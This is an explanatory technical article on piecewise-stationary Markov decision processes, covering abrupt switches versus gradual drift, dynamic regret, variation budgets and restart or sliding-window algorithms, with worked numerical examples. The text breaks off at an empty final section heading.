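# Piecewise-stationary Markov decision processes: abrupt switches at unknown times and gradual drift

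## What a piecewise-stationary Markov decision process is

A piecewise-stationary Markov decision process is a mathematical model of sequential decision-making in which the rules of the environment stay fixed for a while, change abruptly at an unknown time, and then stay fixed again. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s and now underlies most of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from trial, error and reward. An ordinary MDP has one set of rules for all time. This works well enough for a board game, but poorly for a walking robot when a leg motor loses half its power, or for a set of traffic lights when a road closes two streets away.

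### The ordinary MDP

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent making decisions in an environment, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines as everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent sees the current state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state $s'$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the mean reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier, as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*. The state must therefore include everything from the past that still matters.

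A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each state. Its value function $V^\pi$ gives the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows $\pi$ from there. When the task lasts $H$ steps, the value function obeys the Bellman equation,

$$V^\pi_h(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V^\pi_{H+1}(s) = 0,$$

which says that the value at step $h$ is the reward for this step plus the average value of wherever the step leads. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. Anyone who knows $r$ and $P$ can compute one by working backwards from the last step. A reinforcement-learning agent knows neither and has to estimate what it needs from experience.

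In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner base one of their proofs on an MDP with two states, a low state where every action pays 0 and a high state where every action pays 1. Suppose that every action in the high state moves the agent to the low state with probability 0.01 per step. In the low state, most actions move it to the high state with probability 0.01, but one good action does so with probability 0.015. The long-run share of time in the high state is the probability of moving up divided by the sum of the probabilities of moving up and down. The average reward is therefore 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 per step with an ordinary action and 0.015/0.025 = 0.6 with the good one. The optimal policy takes the good action in the low state, and an agent that has not found it earns 0.1 less per step on average. The high state is also more valuable to start in.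 An agent that starts low and takes the good action waits about 67 steps on average for its first reward, while the long-run average is 0.6 per step, so it collects about 40 fewer units of reward than one that starts high.

### Change-points, segments and regimes

The piecewise-stationary version replaces the single MDP with a list of them. Let $T$ be the horizon, the number of steps for which the agent acts, and let the environment change $N$ times, at change-points

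$$1 = c_0 < c_1 < \dots < c_N < c_{N+1} = T+1.$$

The steps from $c_k$ up to, but not including, $c_{k+1}$ form a segment. One regime holds throughout it, meaning one fixed reward function $r_k$ and one fixed kernel $P_k$:

$$r_t = r_k \quad\text{and}\quad P_t = P_k \qquad\text{whenever } c_k \le t < c_{k+1}.$$

At each change-point, at least one entry of the rewards or the kernel jumps to a new value, so $N$ changes make $N+1$ segments. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, call this a switching-MDP problem and specify it completely by a list of regimes and a list of change-points. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use essentially the same definition. The sets of states and actions never change. The definition puts no cap on the size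 of a jump, unlike models with a variation budget, which limits the total amount of change over the horizon. In the two-state MDP above, a change-point might only change which action is the good one.

Auer and colleagues described the model in a remark in their 2008 paper, before it had its name. In their version, the MDP may change a given number of times up to step $T$. They counted the start of time as a change, as do some later writers, so a formula that uses $N$ for the number of changes in one paper may need $N+1$ in another.

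At each step the agent observes the state, its own action, the reward and the next state. It knows which states and actions exist, but it does not know the rewards or the kernel of any regime, or when the change-points fall, and it gets no signal when one has just occurred. In the hardest version it does not know $N$ either. It never observes the reward that a different action would have produced.

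The change-points and the new regimes do not depend on what the agent does. Gajane and colleagues describe an "oblivious adversary" who can make the schedule as harmful to the agent as he likes, but must fix all of it in advance, without watching the agent play. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, motivate changing environments partly with clinical trials, because patients adapt to medical treatments. If the treatments the agent chose cause that adaptation, the strict definition does not cover the case.

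### A two-action example

Much of the theory first appeared for an even simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, treat it as reinforcement learning with a single, known state. Since the next state is always the same, the kernel cannot change, and only the rewards can.

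For example, an agent might choose between two actions, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0 at random. Action A's average reward is 0.8 and action B's is 0.5. The two changes described next are alternatives, each starting from these averages.

| Regime | Mean of A | Mean of B | Optimal action | Loss per step if the agent stays with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 0.8 | 0.5 | A | 0 |
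| After switch 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | B | 0.2 |
| After switch 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | B | 0.1 |

Either switch makes B the right choice, but an agent that does not detect the switch keeps playing A. It then loses 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 reward per step after switch 1 and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 per step after switch 2.

Besson and colleagues measure the size of a change, or jump, by the largest shift in any action's mean, which is 0.5 for switch 1 and 0.4 for switch 2. A larger jump is easier to detect from the data, but how much the change matters depends on the loss, which can be zero even when there is a jump. For example, if A fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the jump would be 0.2 but the loss would be zero, because A would still be the better action.

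### Dynamic regret

Theorists score an agent by its regret, the reward it missed relative to some benchmark. In a changing environment the usual benchmark is a policy that is optimal for whatever regime is in force at each moment, and the shortfall against it is the dynamic regret. For a bandit with mean rewards $\mu_a(t)$ and chosen actions $a_t$ it is

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a \mu_a(t) - \mu_{a_t}(t)\Big)\right].$$

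Suppose the two-action problem runs for 1,000 steps and switch 1 comes halfway. An agent that always plays A earns 400 before the switch and 150 after it, for a total of 550. An agent that always plays B earns 500. The benchmark plays A and then B and earns 400 + 250 = 650, so the agent that always plays A has a dynamic regret of 100, or 0.2 for each of the 500 steps after the switch. An older measure compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. By that measure, the same agent has zero regret, even though it never responded to the switch.

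The usual goal is regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per step approaches zero. A single change that the agent never notices prevents this if the segment after it takes up a fixed share of the horizon.

The term "dynamic regret" is used slightly inconsistently. Alami and colleagues define regret against the current regime, but use "dynamic regret" only for a comparison with the best fixed policy. They criticise that comparison and attribute it to Ortner, Gajane and Auer's *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, among others. That attribution looks wrong, because Ortner and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy of any kind, including policies that vary over time.

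### Episodes, continuing tasks and the diameter

With more than one state it matters whether the agent ever gets to start over. In an episodic task it does. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, let $T$ count episodes of $H$ steps each, and in their model the regime can change only between episodes. Each episode then belongs to a single regime, and dynamic regret adds up the shortfall in value from the starting state $s_1^t$ of each episode:

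$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_1^{t,\star}(s_1^t) - V_1^{t,\pi}(s_1^t)\Big).$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most $H$ reward in a single episode. The next episode begins at a starting state, whatever the agent did in the previous one.

A continuing task has no resets, and a change can catch the agent anywhere. Since the total reward no longer has a natural end, something has to keep it finite. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the common textbook remedy, which is to discount future rewards so that the infinite sum converges. The regret literature on continuing tasks mostly prefers the long-run average reward per step. Writing $\rho^\star_k$ for the best average reward in regime $k$, Gajane and colleagues define regret as

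$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\rho^\star(t) - r_t\big), \qquad \rho^\star(t) = \rho^\star_k \text{ when } c_k \le t < c_{k+1},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent actually received.

This definition needs some assurance that the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, and the diameter supplies it. The diameter of an MDP is the expected travel time between its two most distant states, for a traveller who takes the fastest route:

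$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

The distance between two states can depend on the direction of travel. In the two-state MDP, going up takes about 67 steps with the good action and going down takes 100, so the diameter $D$ is 100. When $D$ is finite, the best average reward $\rho^\star_k$ is the same for every starting state.

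Auer and colleagues, who introduced the diameter, explain why regret bounds seem to need it. An agent that explores will sometimes enter a bad part of the MDP, and it may take about $D$ steps to get back, losing reward in the meantime. If $D$ is infinite, one exploratory step can leave the agent unable to return. For a single unchanging MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that their algorithm's regret grows at most like $DS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that for every algorithm there is an MDP on which its regret is at least a constant times $\sqrt{DSAT}$. In the piecewise-stationary case, $D$ has to bound the diameter of every regime.

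Right after a change, even a policy with full knowledge of the process may be in a state up to $D$ expected steps from those where the new regime gives high reward. The formula with $\rho^\star(t)$ leaves out this delay and counts the new average reward immediately. Ortner and colleagues instead use the highest total reward that any policy could have collected from the initial state. They note that with a limited number of changes, the two benchmarks differ only by the order of the number of changes times $D$. For 20 changes and a diameter of 100, the difference is on the order of 2,000 units of reward, which is small over a million steps but very large over five thousand.

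### Four conditions of fit

Any sequence of environments fits the bare definition if the segments can be one step long. The model is useful for a real problem only when four further conditions hold, at least roughly:

1. The jump is large relative to the noise in the data.
2. Segments are long relative to the time that the agent needs to detect a change and relearn.
3. The agent does not directly observe the cause of the change.
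4. The change leaves a trace in data that the agent can collect.

**Jump and noise.** To tell apart two distributions whose means differ by $\Delta$, an agent typically needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026, *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*). Establishing a fall of 0.05 in the mean of action A would therefore take roughly a hundred times as many plays as establishing the fall of 0.5 in switch 1. Many proofs assume that small changes don't occur. For example, *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) requires every shift in a mean to exceed a threshold that the agent knows in advance.

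Gafni and colleagues drop that requirement and argue that trying to detect every change is a mistake. Their learner takes no actions. It predicts a mean that jumps from time to time, and its loss is the squared error. An unnoticed jump of $\Delta$ adds $\Delta^2$ to the loss per step for about $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ steps, where $\sigma$ measures the noise, so the total is about $\sigma^2$ whatever the size of the jump. Consistent with this, their bound on total regret grows like $\sigma^2 (N+1)\log T$ and assumes no minimum jump size. The argument is weaker for an agent that chooses actions, because its loss per step may be proportional to $\Delta$ rather than $\Delta^2$. In that case, a jump that takes $1/\Delta^2$ steps to notice adds about $1/\Delta$ to the total loss, so moderately small jumps do the most damage. Very small jumps add little because the segment ends before much loss accumulates.

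**Segment length.** After detecting a change, the agent still has to learn the new regime. The lower bound of Auer and colleagues indicates how long that can take. A regret of $\sqrt{DSAL}$ over a segment of $L$ steps averages $\sqrt{DSA/L}$ per step. With 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 40, $DSA$ is 4,000, so in the worst case a segment has to last about 400,000 steps before the average loss falls to a tenth of its value at 4,000 steps. Real problems are often easier than the worst case, but if the environment changes every few thousand steps, such an agent may never have time to benefit from what it learns.

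Segment length and jump size trade off against each other. *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020) expresses this in a single assumption, which requires longer stationary periods on both sides of smaller changes. If the periods take up a fixed share of the horizon, the changes may be as small as $(\log T/T)^{1/4}$, or about 0.06 for a million steps, ignoring constants. Short segments can also affect later detection. When a detector misses a change, its baseline mixes two regimes, which Gafni and colleagues show makes the next change harder to detect.

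It is unclear how strictly the condition must hold in practice. For their guarantee, Gerogiannis and colleagues need each segment to be long enough for the detector to catch the last change and then gather a clean sample before the next one. Their experiments violate this requirement almost everywhere. In the harshest setting, the environment changed about 659 times in 50,000 episodes, or once every 76 episodes on average, and their algorithm still collected more reward than every competitor. This comparison doesn't show how far the algorithm fell short of the best possible policy.

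The piecewise-stationary model assumes that the agent can't see what changed the rules, because a cause it can see belongs in the state. Gafni and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company that tracks demand in one zone of a city, where weather, public events and transit disruptions make demand jump. If the company gives its algorithm the weather report, the start of rain is not a change-point, because "raining" is part of the state of one larger, stationary MDP. The piecewise-stationary model still applies to causes missing from the data, such as a burst water main that nobody logged. If a hidden cause takes only a few recurring forms, hidden-parameter and hidden-mode models are designed to use that structure, which the piecewise-stationary model ignores.

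**A trace in the data.** The two switches in the example differ most on this condition. After switch 1, an agent that keeps playing A sees its reward fall from 0.8 to 0.3 per step, so it gets evidence of the switch without exploring. After switch 2, A still yields exactly 0.8, so the agent sees no sign of a change unless it plays B, which a good learner rarely does. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, attribute the poor performance of standard algorithms in changing environments to this habit, because the faster an algorithm settles on the best action, the fewer samples it has of the others when one of them improves. The condition still holds for switch 2 because the agent could play B occasionally, though it would lose 0.3 in reward each time it did so before the switch.

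Some control problems behave like switch 1 throughout. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that estimates a system's parameters while it steers the output. Under ideal control the output contains only irreducible noise, so the changes that the analysis allows can be detected during normal operation by comparing the output with that noise level.

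With many states, the agent must also be able to reach the states where the change happened. Gerogiannis and colleagues assume that an agent acting at random reaches every state, at each step of an episode, with at least some fixed probability $p$. Because the probabilities of $S$ states sum to one, $p$ cannot exceed $1/S$. With 100 states and 4 actions, the agent therefore encounters the rarest state-action pair at a given step in at most one random episode in 400, and it cannot observe a change confined to that pair in the other episodes. They extend the method to infinitely many states by assuming that rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features, so that a well-chosen sample of states can represent the rest. If the available features do not span every direction in which the environment can change, some changes are undetectable by any algorithm.

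## Abrupt switches compared with gradual drift

Many environments change a little at every step, as when a motor wears out or customers' tastes shift. This drift has no change-points worth finding, so theorists measure how much the rewards and transition probabilities change in total instead of how often they change. The choice of measure affects which guarantees are possible and often which algorithm to use.

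### Counting changes and adding them up

Papers on regret bounds usually write $L$ for the number of changes. Counting the first time step as a change makes little difference to the orders of magnitude below.

A count treats a jump of 0.5 and a jump of 0.000005 alike. The variation budget adds up the sizes instead. Ortner and colleagues define one part for rewards and one for transitions:

$$V^r = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{s,a} \big| r_t(s,a) - r_{t-1}(s,a) \big|, \qquad V^p = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big| P_t(s' \mid s,a) - P_{t-1}(s' \mid s,a) \big| .$$

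The inner sum in $V^p$ runs over all next states $s'$, and the total is $V = V^r + V^p$. $V$ is called a budget because a theorem assumes an upper limit on it and holds for any pattern of change within that limit. Only the largest change at each step counts, so changing one reward by 0.1 uses as much of the budget as changing all of them by 0.1.

A small change in the kernel can have a larger effect on reward. In the two-state MDP described earlier, changing which action is good adds only 0.01 to $V^p$, but an agent that misses the change earns 0.5 per step instead of 0.6. Ortner and colleagues prove that the best average reward can move by at most $V^r + D V^p$ in total, where the diameter $D$ is 100 in this example. The best average reward would be a poor measure of change, since it stays at 0.6 when a different action becomes the good one.

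A stricter model, the Lipschitz model, limits the speed of change. As *Non-Stationarity in RL* defines it, there are constants $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_p$ such that over any $k$ steps

$$|r_{t+k}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)| \le \lambda_r k, \qquad W_1\big(P_{t+k}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_t(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \lambda_p k .$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability that moves by how far it moves, so a shift to a nearby state counts less than a shift to a distant one. The model fits switches poorly. If a mean reward falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in one step, $\lambda_r$ must be at least 0.5, which would also allow a fall that large at every step.

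### Scheduled restarts and sliding windows

The simplest response to change is to forget on a timetable, without trying to detect anything. The classic algorithms of this kind build on UCRL2, which Auer and colleagues designed for a fixed MDP. It works in rounds:

1. For each state and action, it computes the average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate, with a width that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, and considers every MDP that fits inside all the intervals.
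3. It picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows the optimal policy for it. This optimism draws the agent towards actions that it has rarely tried.
4. When the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, it begins a new round.

In a changing environment, the averages mix old and new rules while the intervals keep shrinking, so the true MDP can fall outside them. Auer and colleagues therefore discard all data at steps $\lceil i^3/\ell^2 \rceil$ for $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, where $\ell$ is the number of segments. With ten changes in a million steps, this means nearly 500 restarts, the last of them about 6,000 steps apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

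$$65\, \ell^{1/3}\, T^{2/3} D S \sqrt{A \log (T/\delta)} .$$

Ortner and colleagues replace the count with the variation budget. Their $i$-th phase lasts $\lceil i^2/V^2 \rceil$ steps, and they widen every interval by the amount of variation within the phase, so that slightly outdated samples can't rule out the current MDP. The resulting bound is

$$74\, V^{1/3}\, T^{2/3} D S \sqrt{A \log (16 S^2 A T^5/\delta)} .$$

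The algorithm needs the amount of variation within each phase as an input, which is a strong assumption when the agent doesn't know what is changing.

A sliding window forgets continuously instead. In the version by Gajane and colleagues, UCRL2 computes its estimates from the last $W$ steps only, and no round can last longer than $W$ steps. Their regret bound for $N$ changes shows the trade-off directly:

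$$2NW + 66.12\, \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}}\, D S \sqrt{A \log (T/\delta)} .$$

The term $2NW$ accounts for regret from stale data, since each change can spoil at most the round in which it falls and the next one. The other term accounts for regret from having too little data, and it falls as the window grows. Ignoring constants and the size of the MDP, the two balance at $W = (T/N)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For ten changes in a million steps, the window is about 2,150 steps and each term is about 21,500. The segments last some 90,000 steps on average, so the agent discards much data that is still valid.

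Under drift, the same reasoning gives a slightly different phase length. Learning afresh for $\theta$ steps incurs regret of about $\sqrt{\theta}$, so the $T/\theta$ phases together incur about $T/\sqrt{\theta}$. Each unit of variation makes the data misleading for up to $\theta$ steps, so a total variation of $V$ adds about $\theta V$. The sum is smallest when $\theta$ is around $(T/V)^{2/3}$, where it is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

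The constants in these theorems are too large for the formulas to be directly useful. For ten changes in a million steps, $65\,\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is already about 1.4 million before the factors for the MDP's size, although regret cannot exceed one million. Gajane and colleagues' formula for the best window, applied to the two-state MDP with two actions and a failure probability of 0.1, gives about 1.5 million steps, which is longer than the horizon, so the agent would never discard any data. The bounds are more useful for comparing how regret grows than for choosing a window.

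Restarts help in simulation under both kinds of change. In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) restart an algorithm that learns the value of each action directly, without estimating a kernel. They tested it on a "combination lock", a task that makes exploration especially difficult, with 30 runs for each setting. When the task changed abruptly, the algorithm collected 1.36 times as much reward with restarts as without them. It also collected more reward with restarts when the task changed gradually.

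### A million steps with a variation of five

The order $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is not the best possible when switches are few. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, give the optimal order as

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\;\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\},$$

ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. Their algorithm, MASTER, reaches it without knowing $L$ or $V$, although in MDPs without resets it needs to know the largest diameter instead. They note that fixed restart periods, fixed windows and fixed discounting of old data reach $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best, even when $L$ is known. This limit concerns the worst case. Auer and colleagues cite two bandit papers with bounds of order $\sqrt{LT \log T}$, one of them by Garivier and Moulines, who use a sliding window. Garivier and Moulines treat the best action's lead over the others as a constant,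 and with a clear lead a much shorter window is enough.

Suppose that in the two-action problem, action B's mean is fixed at 0.5 and action A's mean switches between 0.8 and 0.3 ten times over a million steps. The ten jumps of 0.5 give $V = 5$. Ignoring constants, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 3,200 and $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is about 17,100, so the guarantee based on the number of changes is more than five times tighter.

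Now replace the ten jumps with ten slides, each of which moves A's mean by 0.000005 per step for 100,000 steps. $V$ is still 5 and the variation rate is still 17,100. But something now changes at every step, so $L$ is about a million and $\sqrt{LT}$ equals $T$. That guarantee is useless, because every agent meets it. Between these extremes, the same variation of 5 can come in any number of equal steps:

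| Number of changes | Size of each | Steps between changes | $\sqrt{LT}$ | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 17,100 |
| 292 | 0.017 | 3,420 | 17,100 | 17,100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 100 | 100,000 | 17,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 17,100 |

The two orders are equal at $L = V^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, or about 292 changes. Detecting a jump of size $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. For a jump of 0.017, this is about 3,420 samples, which is also the length of a segment when there are 292 changes. With fewer changes, each segment is long enough for the agent to find the change-point and use all the data since then. With more changes, a segment ends before the agent can distinguish it from the previous one, and only the total movement matters.

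Some processes can be much easier than these rates suggest. When A's expected reward drifts past B's, the two actions are almost equally good for a while, so a wrong choice loses little reward. The difference grows by 0.000005 per step, and after roughly 3,400 steps the agent has enough evidence to switch, having lost about 30 units of reward. Ten such crossings lose about 300 units, plus whatever the agent loses by occasionally trying the other action. The loss would approach 17,100 only if the two actions stayed nearly equal throughout and the better one kept changing.

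### Whether one model contains the other

On a finite horizon, both models formally cover every sequence of $T$ MDPs, because any such sequence has at most $T-1$ changes and a finite variation $V$. *Non-Stationarity in RL* calls the piecewise-stationary MDP a special case of bounded variation. This holds because $N$ changes add at most $N$ to the reward variation and $2N$ to the transition variation. But an analysis that uses only $V$ gives up the better guarantee for rare switches.

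The lower bounds make the relationship clearer. Mao and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, there is a changing MDP without resets on which its regret is at least of order

$$S^{1/3} A^{1/3} V^{1/3} D^{2/3} T^{2/3} .$$

The MDP they use to prove their bound changes only through abrupt switches, although the bound allows any kind of change within the budget. They keep the rewards fixed throughout, divide the horizon into equal segments, and hold the kernel constant within each one. At every boundary, they replace it with a new kernel that is hard to learn and about which the earlier data give no information.

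*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) does the same for linear bandits, in which an action's reward is a weighted sum of its known features. Each block of $H$ rounds has its own unknown weights, of size about $1/\sqrt{H}$, so the block ends at about the time a learner could have identified them. The learner loses about $\sqrt{H}$ in reward per block, or $T/\sqrt{H}$ in total. The variation budget determines how short the blocks can be. With $V=5$ and a million steps, the same construction for two actions gives about 292 blocks of 3,420 steps (the second row of the table), so the worst case for "drift" is a few hundred small switches.

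Neither lower bound follows from the statement of the other alone. Under the variation bound, some process with $V=5$ is hard, but that process may have any number of changes, so the bound implies nothing about processes with ten changes. A process with five changes has a reward variation of at most 5, so the switching bound does apply to the variation class, but it gives only $\sqrt{5T}$, or about 2,200 instead of 17,100. Connecting the two bounds requires the construction behind the theorems, which uses jumps just small enough to be hard to detect.

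Drift can also be approximated by segments. Gafni and colleagues describe work by Huang and Wang (2025) that divides gradual change into "quasi-stationary" segments. In the example with ten slides, the total movement within a segment of 3,420 steps is 0.017, about the same as the statistical error of a mean estimated from 3,420 samples, so the agent loses little by treating the segment as stationary. However, the analyst chooses the segment boundaries, and they don't mark abrupt changes that a detector could find.

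Smooth drift can be easier to handle than its total variation suggests, because smoothness limits where the mean can go next, while an abrupt jump can come without warning. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) gives an algorithm with regret of order $T^{3/5}$ for smoothly varying rewards, compared with the $T^{2/3}$ that is optimal without smoothness. For a million steps, that is about 4,000 instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants. The paper also proves a general lower bound of $T^{(\beta+1)/(2\beta+1)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a smoother curve. This bound approaches the $\sqrt{T}$ regret of a stationary bandit as $\beta$ grows, but the paper only conjectures that algorithms can match the bound for $\beta \ge 3$.

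Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, try to describe what $V$ leaves out. They treat the changing MDP as a path and measure three properties of it:

- Length is the total change in rewards and transitions, much like $V$.
- Curvature is how much the speed of change itself varies, so it is zero for a steady ramp and high for an oscillation.
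- A kink is a point at which two actions tie for best in some state. There, an arbitrarily small drift can flip the optimal action.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the length, curvature and kink terms bounds how far the optimal values can move. Length alone seems to be enough for a bound, because the optimal value is a maximum over policies and can't change by more than the largest change in any policy's value. When B replaces A as the better action, for instance, the best available mean reward passes from A's mean to B's without a jump. The curvature and kink terms are more useful for deciding how fast to learn. Zhang and colleagues estimate all three quantities during learning and use them to adjust the step sizes. They report the largest improvements over fixed settings when the environment oscillates or the best action changes often.

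### Drift that never slows

Gerogiannis and colleagues (2024) point out that if the change per step never falls below some fixed positive amount, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the optimal worst-case regret. The agent's data go out of date as fast as it collects them, so it cannot guarantee that its average regret per step will shrink toward zero.

Suppose a mean moves by $\varepsilon$ per step and the agent averages the last $W$ samples. The noise in the average is about $1/\sqrt{W}$, and the oldest samples are off by $\varepsilon W$. These two errors are equal at $W = \varepsilon^{-2/3}$, where each is $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. A longer window increases the error from drift and a shorter one increases the noise, so an error of about this size remains however long the agent learns. If actions are close enough for such an error to matter at every step, the regret over $T$ steps is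 about $\varepsilon^{1/3}T$. According to *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024), Krishnamurthy and Gopalan proved in 2021 that this order is optimal for bandits with a fixed limit on drift. For $\varepsilon = 0.000005$, the best window is 3,420 steps and the loss is 0.017 per step, which adds up to 17,100 over a million steps and twice that over two million.

A permanent loss of 0.017 per step makes regret linear, but it may be acceptable, and it is only the worst case. If all rewards rise and fall together, $V$ can keep growing forever while the best policy stays the same, and an agent that has found this policy loses nothing.

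Under both abrupt switches and gradual drift, the agent's average loss approaches zero only if change becomes rarer or smaller. Switches that keep coming at a steady pace force linear regret. For example, one switch every 10,000 steps makes $L = T/10{,}000$ and $\sqrt{LT} = T/100$. Under gradual drift, regret can be sublinear even if the environment never settles down to a stationary state. If the change at step $t$ is $1/t$, the total variation $V$ grows like $\log T$, so the rules need not converge, but $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is still sublinear. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that sublinear regret under gradual change requires the environment to become stationary. They contrast this with piecewise-stationary environments, which only need segments that grow fast enough with the horizon, but the two models differ less than that contrast suggests.

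### Ramps, tiny jumps and shocks

Real changes often fall between the two models. A valve that sticks over five minutes produces a fast ramp, which is a switch for most purposes, but $L$ counts every step of the ramp as a change. If each of the ten jumps in the example becomes a ramp of 300 steps, $L$ rises from 10 to 3,000 and $\sqrt{LT}$ from about 3,200 to 55,000, although the problem has hardly changed. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 3,000 during all ten ramps. It makes more sense to count each ramp as one change and add this 3,000, for a total of about 6,200. With ramps of 10,000 steps, the added term would be 100,000, so the variation rate of 17,100 is the better guide.

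Fast ramps can still be a problem for an algorithm that waits for an alarm before restarting. If the alarm comes halfway up the ramp, the first samples collected after the restart will be out of date by the time the ramp ends, and the algorithm may have to restart again.

A process with many tiny jumps satisfies the definition of a piecewise-stationary MDP but behaves like drift. With 10,000 jumps of 0.0005, the agent would need about four million samples to detect a single jump, but it gets only 100 before the next one. Ortner and colleagues give such processes as the main reason to prefer their bound. They write that the older bound, $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, becomes trivial once $L$ is of order $T^{1/3}$. This must be a slip, because the expression reaches $T$ only when $L$ is of order $T$. Their bound is still better well before that point if the jumps are small enough that $V$ is far below $L$.

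Drift mixed with rare shocks is harder to classify, and perhaps the most realistic of these cases. Suppose that the ten jumps of 0.5 remain, and the rewards also drift by 0.1 in total between them. Then $L$ is about a million and $V$ is 5.1, so the better of the regret guarantees based on $L$ and $V$ is about 17,200. An agent that knew when the jumps occurred could do better by restarting at each one and using a drift method in between. Its regret would be of order $\sqrt{10\,T}$ for the jumps plus $0.1^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for the drift, or about 7,800. A little drift therefore increases the regret of a piecewise-stationary method by less than one would expect from $L$, provided that the method can still detect the jumps.

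*Adaptive Requesting in Decentralized Edge Networks via Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) uses a split of this kind for a bandit whose rewards may drift between change-points. One part of the regret comes from intervals between a jump and its detection by the algorithm. The rest comes from intervals in which drift builds up until it triggers a reset. The paper bounds the two parts separately and adds the bounds.

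A more ambitious model comes from Dam (2025), in *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. He assumes that a few hidden factors cause most of the change in the kernel:

$$P_{t+1} - P_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k(t)\, v_k w_k^{\top} + \epsilon_t .$$

In the traffic example, one factor is the weather. The vector $v_k$ marks the states and actions that rain affects, $w_k$ describes where the probability goes (towards slower lanes, for example), and the number $u_k(t)$ follows the intensity of the storm. The remainder $\epsilon_t$ contains occasional local shocks, which can use at most a fraction $\delta_B$ of the transition budget. The algorithm separates the factors from the remainder, forecasts each $u_k$ and combines the forecast with the observed frequencies. If rain slows traffic on a hundred links in the same way, the agent can learn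 about all of them from a few.

Dam reports a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, which includes a term $D\sqrt{KT}$ for the structured drift and $D\,\delta_B V^p$ for the shocks. Other terms, such as $L_{\max}V^r$, multiply the variation by the length of the longest round. He argues that the bound is compatible with Mao and colleagues' lower bound because theirs assumes no structure.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Dam's assumption concerns only the transitions. His theorem therefore also covers a bandit with freely changing rewards, where regret of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. His bound there reduces to about $\sqrt{T} + L_{\max}V^r$, and the algorithm can cap its rounds at any fixed length, so for long horizons the bound falls below that minimum. The likely cause is that the algorithm averages rewards over its entire history, while the analysis counts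 only changes since the current round began. Dam's paper has no experiments. The decomposition is still a sensible way to describe drift with shocks, but the $\sqrt{T}$ rate is unreliable.

### Experiments with continuous drift

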